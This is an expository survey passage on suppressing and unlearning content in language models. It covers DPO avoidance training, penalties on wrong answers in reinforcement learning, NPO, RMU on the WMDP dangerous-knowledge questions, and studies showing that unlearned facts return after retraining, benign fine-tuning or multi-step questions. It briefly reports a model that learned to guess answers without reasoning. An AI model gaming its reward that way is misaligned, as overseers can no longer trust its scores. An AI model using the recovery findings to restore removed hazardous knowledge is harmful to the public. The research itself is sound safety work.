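*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of avoidance. The title refers to the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant after being told not to. Telling a model to avoid a subject puts the subject's name in its context, which can make the model more likely to mention it.

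The researchers built their preference pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. One was the forbidden subject and the other the permitted one.
2. Another model wrote conversations that began with the permitted subject and ended with a chatbot mentioning the forbidden one.
3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the mention.
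4. The rewritten reply became the better answer and the original the worse one.

This produced 162,000 conversations. The researchers then trained two OpenHermes models, which derive from Llama 2, with DPO. In training and testing, a system prompt told the chatbot which subject to avoid and which to discuss instead. The test used subjects that had not appeared in training, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden one:

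| Model | Mentions without the instruction | Mentions with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction did not help the OpenHermes models before training, but it cut mentions by about half afterwards. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-4's judgements and agreed with 94.5% and 98.5% of them. General ability hardly changed, although the larger model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.09. All these models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

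The models learned to avoid whatever subject an instruction named. Without the instruction, they mentioned the subject at the same rate as before, so they had not learned to avoid particular subjects. The researchers intended this because they wanted one model that different users could restrict in different ways, and they thought preparing separate data for every subject would cost too much. A developer who wants a model never to bring up the 450 °F claim would have to keep the instruction in every prompt or train on pairs without it.

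A rewritten reply often resembles the original, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that displacement is more likely when the two replies are similar. Castricato and colleagues did not report the probabilities of the two replies, but displacement may well have occurred. It would have done little harm in their task, because almost any reply that leaves out the forbidden subject counts as a success. The same applies to CRINGE when the task is to avoid abuse, because almost any reply that isn't abusive succeeds.

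The results do not show that the models forgot or came to doubt anything. The researchers tested only one forbidden subject at a time and left whole categories of subjects to future work.

### Preference training for factual accuracy

Where the probability goes matters much more for false claims. Castricato and colleagues cite 2023 work by Katherine Tian and colleagues, who used preference training to make a model invent fewer facts. They sampled several answers from the model and ranked them by how accurate their claims seemed, judging either by reference texts or by the model's confidence. They then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

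Ranking answers by accuracy can reward a model for leaving out a doubtful claim as well as for correcting it. For example, an answer about cakes that never mentions a temperature contains no error about temperature. Scores may therefore improve because the model avoids such claims rather than because it disbelieves them.

A pair that states both the correct figure and the wrong one gives clearer guidance. For example, suppose a model gives 450 a probability of 0.6, 400 a probability of 0.3 and the correct 350 a probability of 0.1, and is trained to prefer "Cakes bake at 350" to "Cakes bake at 450". If only the output weights change, one step with η and β both at 1 raises 350 from 0.100 to 0.199 and lowers 450 from 0.600 to 0.439. It also raises the other wrong figure, 400, from 0.300 to 0.362.

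The contrastive token loss would have raised the correct token's probability further, to 0.298. Its updates are stronger when the model gives the wrong token a higher probability than the correct one. The strength of DPO's updates depends only on how much the model has improved since the reference model, so its first update is equally strong whether or not the model already favors the correct token.

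This matters most when the model initially gives the false answer a much higher probability than the true one. Suppose the false answer starts out 1,000 times as likely. By the time training has reduced this ratio to about 32, the loss with β at 1 has fallen by more than 95%, leaving little pressure to reduce the ratio further. With β at 0.1, the loss would have fallen by only 23%, so a smaller β maintains that pressure for longer. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which DPO failed to reverse a model's ranking of the two answers.

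The source of the answers also limits what the model can learn. If the model in the example generates both answers, only 18% of pairs will contain one correct figure and one wrong one. Most of the rest will contain two wrong figures, and a very few will contain two correct ones. A developer who already knows the correct figure can write the better answer instead, but the model may assign that answer a very low probability.

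Pairs about the baking temperature would also mainly train direct answers. In Tian and Rizoiu's card game, later training on the truth corrected what the models said but not the decisions that depended on it. Preference pairs on the same direct questions might well have the same limit. A developer could add pairs about consequences, such as oven code that sets 177 °C ranked above code that sets 232 °C, which would at least reward the model for acting on the correct temperature.

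## Penalising wrong answers the model produced itself

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs only a way to tell whether an answer is right, whereas a preference pair needs two answers to the same question. The model samples several answers to a question, such as a maths problem with a known solution, and a program gives each right answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the updated model samples new answers, the negative examples are on-policy, meaning they are mistakes the model currently makes.

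### What one penalty does to the probabilities

For a question x and a sampled answer y with reward r, the simplest loss is

L = −r · log p(y|x)

When r is 1, this is next-token likelihood on the model's own answer. When r is −1, the signs reverse, which gives the update behind the squeezing effect. The sampled token's logit falls by η(1 − p_n), and every other token's logit rises by η·p_i, in proportion to its current probability. The table returns to the model that favours 450 and shows one step with η = 1 for each answer it might sample:

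| Token | Before | After a penalty on 450 | After a penalty on 400 | After a reward for 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.808 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.110 | 0.279 |
| 350 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.082 | 0.308 |

Penalising 450 mostly raises the probability of 400, and penalising 400 makes the correct figure, 350, less likely. Rewarding 350 triples its probability, but the model gives that answer only one time in ten.

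Over many samples, the two penalties partly cancel. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, they lower the logit of 450 by 0.06 and of 400 by 0.03, and raise the logit of 350 by 0.09. Rewarding only the right answers produces exactly the same average changes, because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting a constant from every reward does not affect the average on-policy update. Any difference between learning from right answers and learning from wrong ones must therefore come from the limited number of samples, or from training details such as making several updates on the same batch of answers.

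### Training only on mistakes

The difference is large in practice. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on their right answers and others only on their wrong ones. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. For comparison, they also trained models with PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), two standard methods that use both kinds of answer. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same question from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

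The researchers measured the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers was right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
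| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Wrong answers, plus a small reward for right ones | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On a single try, penalties alone did nearly as well on MATH as the standard methods. They also preserved the original model's success rate over 256 tries, while training on right answers alone reduced it. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column are only one to four problems.

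The model trained on right answers lost diversity. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, dropped quickly, while training with penalties alone kept entropy close to its original level. Many problems have several good solutions, and eight samples will miss most of them. Rewarding a sampled solution lowers the logits of all the others, including the good ones, whereas penalising a wrong solution raises the logits of the alternatives.

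Penalties seem to bring out abilities the model already has. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its optional long reasoning turned off. Penalties alone raised its single-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it had scored with long reasoning before this training. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

For the last row of the table, the researchers multiplied the reward for right answers by 0.1. This small reward also made training more stable. With penalties alone, performance declined after several hundred steps.

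### Other models and other weights

All the models in that study came from the Qwen family. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and got less favourable results. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than training on both right and wrong answers did. They damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up writing garbled text, probably because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. When trained only on right answers, that model learned to guess the answer without working through the problem.

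Tang and colleagues then varied how much right and wrong answers counted when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did best on validation problems when wrong answers counted twice as much as right ones. Heavier penalties kept its answers diverse but slowed its progress.

The newest test, reported by Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, used programming problems and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Models trained with extra weight on failures learned quickly at first, but later their rewards fell, they solved fewer problems when given 100 tries at each, and ordinary GRPO caught up. The researchers attributed this to wrong programs failing in many unrelated ways, whereas correct ones resemble each other. The effects of penalising particular mistakes therefore largely cancel out, leaving a general push against tokens that do not belong in code. In the 7-billion-parameter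 model, up to 90% of the change in weights ended up in the output layer.

The two groups give opposite advice about when to emphasise penalties. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before ordinary training. Decugis and colleagues start with equal weights and increase the weight on failures only when entropy falls below a target. At 7 billion parameters, their schedule reached its best single-try accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting did. Their advice is better supported because they tested it directly.

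On-policy penalties can also cause likelihood displacement, the problem seen in preference training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. For some questions it hardly rose, and for others it fell. In these cases the wrong answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format, and the penalty also applied to their correct steps. But removing the penalties altogether lowered average test performance by 1.3%. Weakening the penalty only on the tokens that most lowered the probability of the right answers worked better. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and adds that wrong answers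 have an outsized effect when the model assigns them a low probability.

### Penalising old or borrowed mistakes

Sampling from the current model limits the penalty on a wrong answer, because the model gives that answer less often as it becomes less likely. If the wrong answer 450 has a probability of 0.01, one penalty lowers its logit by 0.99, but the model gives that answer only once in 100 samples, so the average reduction per sample is about 0.01. In a fixed dataset, the same wrong answer appears on every pass and receives almost the full penalty each time.

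Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that such a loss has no minimum, because training can always reduce it by pushing the logits of the wrong answers further down. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, then trained it on this fixed set with rewards of +1 and −1. Accuracy rose, then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output no longer contained an answer in the required form.

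Their remedy multiplies the update for each wrong answer by

min(1, p(y|x) / p_old(y|x))

where p_old is the probability under the model that wrote the answer. If that model gave the answer a probability of 0.1 and the current one gives it 0.001, the penalty has only 1% of its original strength. With this change, training was stable and the model did considerably better than one trained on right answers alone. Accuracy was highest when right answers had only 10–20% of the total weight.

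Arnal and colleagues kept the penalties at full strength and instead adjusted the balance between rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and replaced the model that generated the answers only once every 250 steps. Each answer's weight in the update was its reward minus a baseline. When the baseline equalled the average reward for the question, all seven training runs collapsed. Lowering it by 0.1 made training much more stable. If half the answers to a question are right, this changes the weights only from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. But the weights no longer sum to zero, so the update also pulls the model towards the sampled answers, which gives training a point where it can settle.

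Arnal and colleagues conclude that off-policy training should emphasise successes, because a model learns little from errors it would not make itself. This seems to conflict with the finding that 10–20% is the best share for right answers. The difference is probably due to the taper, which removes most of the penalty from errors the model has stopped making; Arnal and colleagues used nothing similar. The problem also affects ordinary training, because generating answers takes a lot of compute and developers routinely reuse them for several updates, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes.

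The effect of training on wrong answers also depends on the kind of mistake. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training on a larger model's solutions, starting with two right ones per problem. Adding one wrong solution raised average accuracy by 1.40 percentage points, but adding a second lowered it by 0.45. Nearly correct solutions raised it by 2.02 points, while clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.52. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which near misses were also more useful for training than random errors. Deng and colleagues had found that penalising near misses can make right answers less likely too, so near misses seem to be the most informative negative examples but also the ones that most need careful weighting.

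### Errors that penalties barely reach

If a model already holds a false belief firmly, penalties correct it very slowly. In the cake example, the average change in the logit of a wrong answer i is

−η · p_i · p_right

where p_right is the probability of giving the right answer. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, this gave a fall of 0.06 for 450. A model that answers "450" 99.8% of the time and "350" 0.1% of the time gets an average push of only 0.001. If it never answers "350", the penalties cancel out completely on average. Zhu and colleagues count the weak push on confident tokens as an advantage, since it protects grammar and other basic knowledge from stray penalties. It protects a confident falsehood in the same way.

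The model also has to make the error during training. As with preference pairs, the training would have to cover consequences of the false claim, such as oven code, as well as direct questions. With this method, the program must also recognise the mistake. But the developer never has to write the false claim into the training text, so the method avoids the main danger of training on denials.

A reward of −1 doesn't identify what was wrong with an answer. If a recipe has the right ingredients but the wrong temperature, every token gets the same reward, and training can isolate the temperature as the error only by comparing many recipes. Recipes and biographies are also harder to check than mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a stored one. They may contain dozens of claims, some of them partly true or dependent on context.

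### Penalising false answers to factual questions

Short factual questions avoid much of this difficulty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models to answer such questions and compared two reward schemes. The two-way scheme gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way scheme gave 0 for "I don't know" instead.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions. In the last three columns, the model could also consult retrieved documents:

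| Training | Wrong | Right | Don't know | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents | Don't know, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| Two-way reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

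Without documents, the two-way penalty increased the number of false answers. A right guess was rewarded and a wrong one was penalised no more than "I don't know", so the model always guessed. Under the three-way scheme, guessing earns more reward on average than "I don't know" only when the model is right more than half the time. False answers fell by about 33 percentage points, nearly all because the model said "I don't know" instead. Right answers also fell slightly, as the model had learned to avoid answering but had not learned new facts. With documents, it also gave more right answers than before training, because the documents supplied information it could learn to use.

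These scores cover only direct answers, so they don't show whether a model that stopped giving a false answer would still rely on it in another task.

Abstaining can also stop the model from learning the right answer. A model that answers the cake question correctly 10% of the time earns an average of −0.8 when it gives a temperature and 0 when it says "I don't know", so training favours abstaining. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards can make models abstain too often. Once every sampled answer to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. The model would then stop learning from the cake question before it had settled on 350.

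## Unlearning facts and testing whether they are gone

Unlearning aims to remove a fact from a model so that nobody can recover it with a cleverer question or a little more training. Rewarding the model for saying "I don't know", by contrast, can teach it to withhold a fact it still stores. Researchers call the material they want to remove the forget set and the material they want to keep the retain set. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set would achieve this, but it usually costs too much for a large model.

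*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two tasks that are both called unlearning. Untraining undoes the effect of particular documents, while unlearning removes a whole behaviour, including instances outside the forget set. Suppose a model learned the cake claim from 40,000 documents. Untraining 1,000 of them could succeed completely and still leave the model as likely to answer 450 °F as before, because it also learned the claim from the other 39,000. Unlearning is usually the relevant task for negated content.

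### Gradient ascent and why it damages the model

The oldest method reverses the sign of the next-token loss on the forget set:

L = log p(y|x)

As in the squeezing effect, each step lowers the logit of a forget-set token by η(1 − p), so the decrease is close to its maximum, η, when the token's probability p is already near zero.

A simple example is a model that either gives the false oven temperature or doesn't, with one logit z setting the probability p = σ(z) that it does. Initially p = 0.6 and z = 0.4. With η = 1, ten steps of gradient ascent lower z to −7.6 and p to below 0.001. The answer is then gone for practical purposes, but the loss has no minimum, so training keeps lowering z by almost exactly 1 per step, and after 1,000 steps z is −998.

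A real network can produce such extreme logits only by changing weights that it also uses for other text. As with unlikelihood on whole wrong solutions, the loss lowers the probability of ordinary words along with that of the facts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, its general ability quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Their measure of forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, because the model had moved past the point where it resembled one that had never seen the data.

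A common fix, gradient difference, adds the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. This preserves some of the model's other abilities, but the forgetting term still has no minimum.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived a gentler loss from DPO, which compares the gain in log-probability of a better answer with that of a worse one. They treated each answer in the forget set as a worse answer that has no better partner. Dropping the better answer's term from the DPO loss and multiplying by 2/β gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

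L = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)])

Since σ(−a) equals 1/(1 + e^a), this is the same as

L = (2/β) · log(1 + [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]^β)

The loss can't go below zero, a value it approaches as the answer's probability vanishes. Differentiating with respect to log p(y|x) gives the weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

For gradient ascent, the same derivative is always 1, so NPO is gradient ascent with each step multiplied by W. At the start of training, p equals p_ref and W is 1. When the answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold, W is about 0.77 if β is 0.1, and about 0.02 if β is 1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

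Here p is the probability of the whole answer, which affects the choice of β. In an answer of 100 tokens, each token has to become only about 4.5% less likely for the whole answer to become a hundred times less likely. With β at 1, training on long answers would therefore almost stop after small changes to each token's probability.

In the one-logit example, NPO with β = 1 slows down in the way its weight suggests:

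| Steps | z, gradient ascent | z, NPO | p, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.600 |
| 10 | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.049 |
| 100 | −97.6 | −5.7 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | −997.6 | −8.1 | 0.0003 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for logistic regression. Under gradient ascent, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

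Neither loss has a term for what the model should say instead. The next table applies five steps of each to the model that favours 450, again with η and β at 1:

| Token | Before | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.600 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| 400 | 0.300 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| 350 | 0.100 | 0.023 | 0.088 |

Both methods remove most of the false claim's probability, but the model then assigns high probability to another wrong temperature, and the correct one becomes less likely than before. NPO does less of this damage in the same number of steps, mainly because it changes the model less.

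### Forgetting invented authors

Researchers usually test these methods on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the collection of invented authors that Wang and colleagues used in their experiment on loss masking. Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers knew exactly where the models had learned about them, and could train a comparison model without the data on the forgotten authors.

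Their score for forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For a question q, it divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, adjusting each probability for length:

R = [(1/5) Σ_j P(wrong_j|q)^(1/n_j)] / P(right|q)^(1/m)

where n_j and m are the numbers of tokens. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance. A model that knows the author gives a low ratio. A model that has never heard of her has no particular reason to prefer either genre.

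A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios in the unlearned model with that in the comparison model. The p-value of this test is called the forget quality, and a model usually passes if it is above 0.05. A model that had done no unlearning scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A pass means only that the test failed to tell the two models apart, which does not show that they are the same.

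Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, and training on "I don't know". When the models had to forget two authors, none of these methods reached the pass mark. With more authors, some runs scored well on forgetting but produced unusable models. One such model answered a question about a novelist's plans with "running running running". Gradient difference did more damage to knowledge closer to the forget set. Answers about the remaining invented authors worsened most, those about real authors less, and general knowledge hardly at all.

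Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with NPO and checked the models more often. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent did best after the sixth step and then declined sharply. With ten authors, only versions of NPO passed. With 20 authors, only NPO plus a loss on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. This combination also passed when the model had to forget 20% or 30% of the authors, and it passed at 50% and 90% after the researchers increased the weight on the retain set.

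Increasing that weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves the model's sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them. This fits the answers they saw, which were fluent and had the right form but were wrong. When asked about a forgotten author, a model trained this way gives a made-up answer instead of replying that it doesn't know.

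These results are strong evidence that NPO does less harm than gradient ascent, but weaker evidence that it removes more of the targeted data. The main comparison took each method at its best point in training, which the researchers could find only because they had the comparison model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two losses on the same authors and found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more effectively. NPO's adaptive weight protects the rest of the model, but it also stops the unlearning of the forget set earlier.

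### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and acts on the numbers inside the network. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, here in slightly different notation:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖²

In this formula h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction, c sets how far to push the hidden states, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the hidden states for every forbidden text towards the same arbitrary point, so the later layers receive no information that distinguishes one dangerous question from another. Unlike gradient ascent, this term has a minimum, which it reaches when the hidden state equals c·u. The second term keeps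 the hidden states for other text where they were.

RMU tries to make a model forget by steering its hidden states. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this makes the model less confident of each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

The method comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry. An early version of their method, called CUT, did not use a random direction. It subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert" in some field from those for "You are a novice", and pushed the model in the resulting direction. These are the scores before and after CUT, where guessing would give 25%:

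| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The general average does not show that scores also fell a lot on ordinary virology and computer security, which are close to the target. Scores on college biology and computer science stayed about the same.

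Li and colleagues also looked for traces of the removed knowledge. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi model, but failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one. They concluded that the knowledge was not merely masked. But the search covered only one question from each field, and probes detect only what appears in the activations, so they would miss a fact that the weights still hold but the early layers no longer retrieve.

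### Refusals, alternative answers and replacement facts

Other methods train the model to replace the unwanted answer with a different reply. The simplest trains it to refuse. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the loss as −log p(r|q), where q is a question about the forbidden subject and r is a refusal such as "I cannot provide information on that."

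Training on refusals aims to make the model avoid a claim, and it mostly changes how a reply begins. For example, a model that used to open its answer to the oven question with "Cakes" 90% of the time might now open with "I don't know" 99% of the time. Training never computes the loss on what follows "Cakes bake at", so the model may still give 450 a probability of 0.6 there. Anything that makes the reply start without the refusal can bring the claim back. Refusals also spread, as Zhang and colleagues found when models trained on "I don't know", either directly or as the preferred answer in DPO, began to give that reply to common-sense questions.

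*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the refusal with a plausible answer to the same question. For example, the preferred answer might say that Carmen Montenegro writes romance, and the rejected one that she writes historical fiction. If every pair used romance, the model would learn it as a new fact and state it confidently, which the paper treats as misinformation. The method instead samples several alternatives for each question so that training favours no single one. This is meant to resemble forgetting, since a model never trained on text about an author would also spread its probability across several answers.

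*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) went further and trained a model on generic text in place of what it knew about the novels. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. A developer who replaces a fact with one consistent falsehood in effect implants a belief, as Slocum and colleagues did with synthetic documents. If this works, the model denies the original fact, which comes closest to disbelief of the three outcomes, but it also asserts the falsehood that replaced it.

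With negated content, the claim to be removed is already false, so the replacement can be the truth. The developer trains the model on plain statements that cakes bake at 350 °F. This doesn't require an unlearning loss, although the developer could weaken the false figure first.

### Retraining on related facts

Most of these methods modify the weights, and *K-Bench* (2026) notes that they all rely on answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what the model still knows. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this assumption in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

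They start with a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, if history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

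Nobody can compute this for a real model, so the researchers estimate it by an experiment:

1. They collect facts that don't help one to guess each other, such as the years of unconnected events.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 in all.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining on some of the facts can't teach the model the last fifth. If the model then answers questions about that fifth correctly, the knowledge must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to output it.

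Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on randomly chosen wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. The facts to be unlearned were ones the model had learned in pretraining, and they came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test, and the dangerous-knowledge questions with overlaps removed. RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered the scores, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. After retraining, accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of retraining recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

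That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, which is 42% of the original's score. A recovery of 88% would then mean that about 79% of the knowledge above guessing had survived. The conclusion still holds after this correction. It also held when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained subjects dropped to 25%, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain why the facts survived.

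The outcome was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on random birthdays for invented people and then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU again left most of it recoverable. With gradient difference and wrong answers, recovery was below 35%, not far above guessing. They suspect fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar gap in models that handle images. Unlearning removed fictitious faces and landmarks added by fine-tuning much faster than real ones known from pretraining.

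TOFU uses only fine-tuned facts, so NPO's success there probably overstates how well it would remove something the model learned in pretraining. The same finding is more encouraging for a developer who has just trained a model on a false claim by mistake. But the birthdays were isolated facts, and a claim may be harder to remove when 40,000 documents have connected it to textbooks, recipes and safety rules.

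Retraining can show that knowledge was hidden but can't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts would not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested retraining on a model built to make hidden facts harder to recover. They trained only the first half of its layers to teach it the birthdays, then trained only the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

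### Knowledge that comes back by other routes

Developers, as well as attackers, might restore a hidden fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models recover forgotten content when someone fine-tunes them on harmless text that doesn't contain it. A company that trains a model to unlearn a fact and later fine-tunes the model for customer service could restore the fact without noticing.

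*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined why this happens in networks simple enough to interpret. The researchers erased one logical rule, fine-tuned the network on unrelated rules, and compared the directions in which the weights moved during the two steps. Nearly all of the relevant movement during fine-tuning directly reversed the erasure. Related rules share weights, so improving one also helps restore the others.

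Indirect questions can recover unlearned facts without further training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two other methods with direct questions and with questions that require several steps of reasoning. Direct questions recovered the facts at rates well above zero, and on most models the multi-step questions recovered them more often. The paper concludes that these methods mainly block the direct route to a fact and leave its connections to other facts in place.

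Some researchers now look for hidden knowledge without trying to extract it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) takes the hidden state for a question that names a subject and subtracts the average hidden state for many versions that leave the name out. This cancels the effect of the wording and isolates what the model associates with the name. For a subject the model has learned, these differences point in a consistent direction. Scattered differences indicate that the association has broken up. The amount of scatter after unlearning predicted how well several methods of recovering the knowledge would work. Such a test needs access to the model's activations but would take much less compute than a round of retraining.

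An unlearning method can be useful even if the knowledge remains hidden in the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes suppression as adequate against people who can only send ordinary prompts to a model on a company's servers. Suppression gives little protection once the weights are public, since anyone can then retrain them to recover the knowledge.

### Distilling into a fresh network

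The failures so far may have occurred only because the losses imitated true ignorance poorly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a nearly perfect imitation. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero.

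The bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle did. They also trained a randomly initialized network to match the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two students had learned from the same outputs and differed only in their initial weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. A loss on outputs can therefore reach its ideal value and still leave an ability in the weights.

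A developer can suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh network (the student) to imitate the suppressed model (the teacher) on unlabelled text. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't copy knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a loss that pushes the teacher's predictions on the forget set towards uniform. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

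The student can only be as good as its teacher. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% after the uniform-prediction method. The student trained from the RMU teacher was also less robust. In *DUET* (2026), a teacher that had collapsed under gradient ascent passed the collapse on to its student. A teacher that was told in its prompt what to withhold worked better, which is context distillation applied to unlearning.

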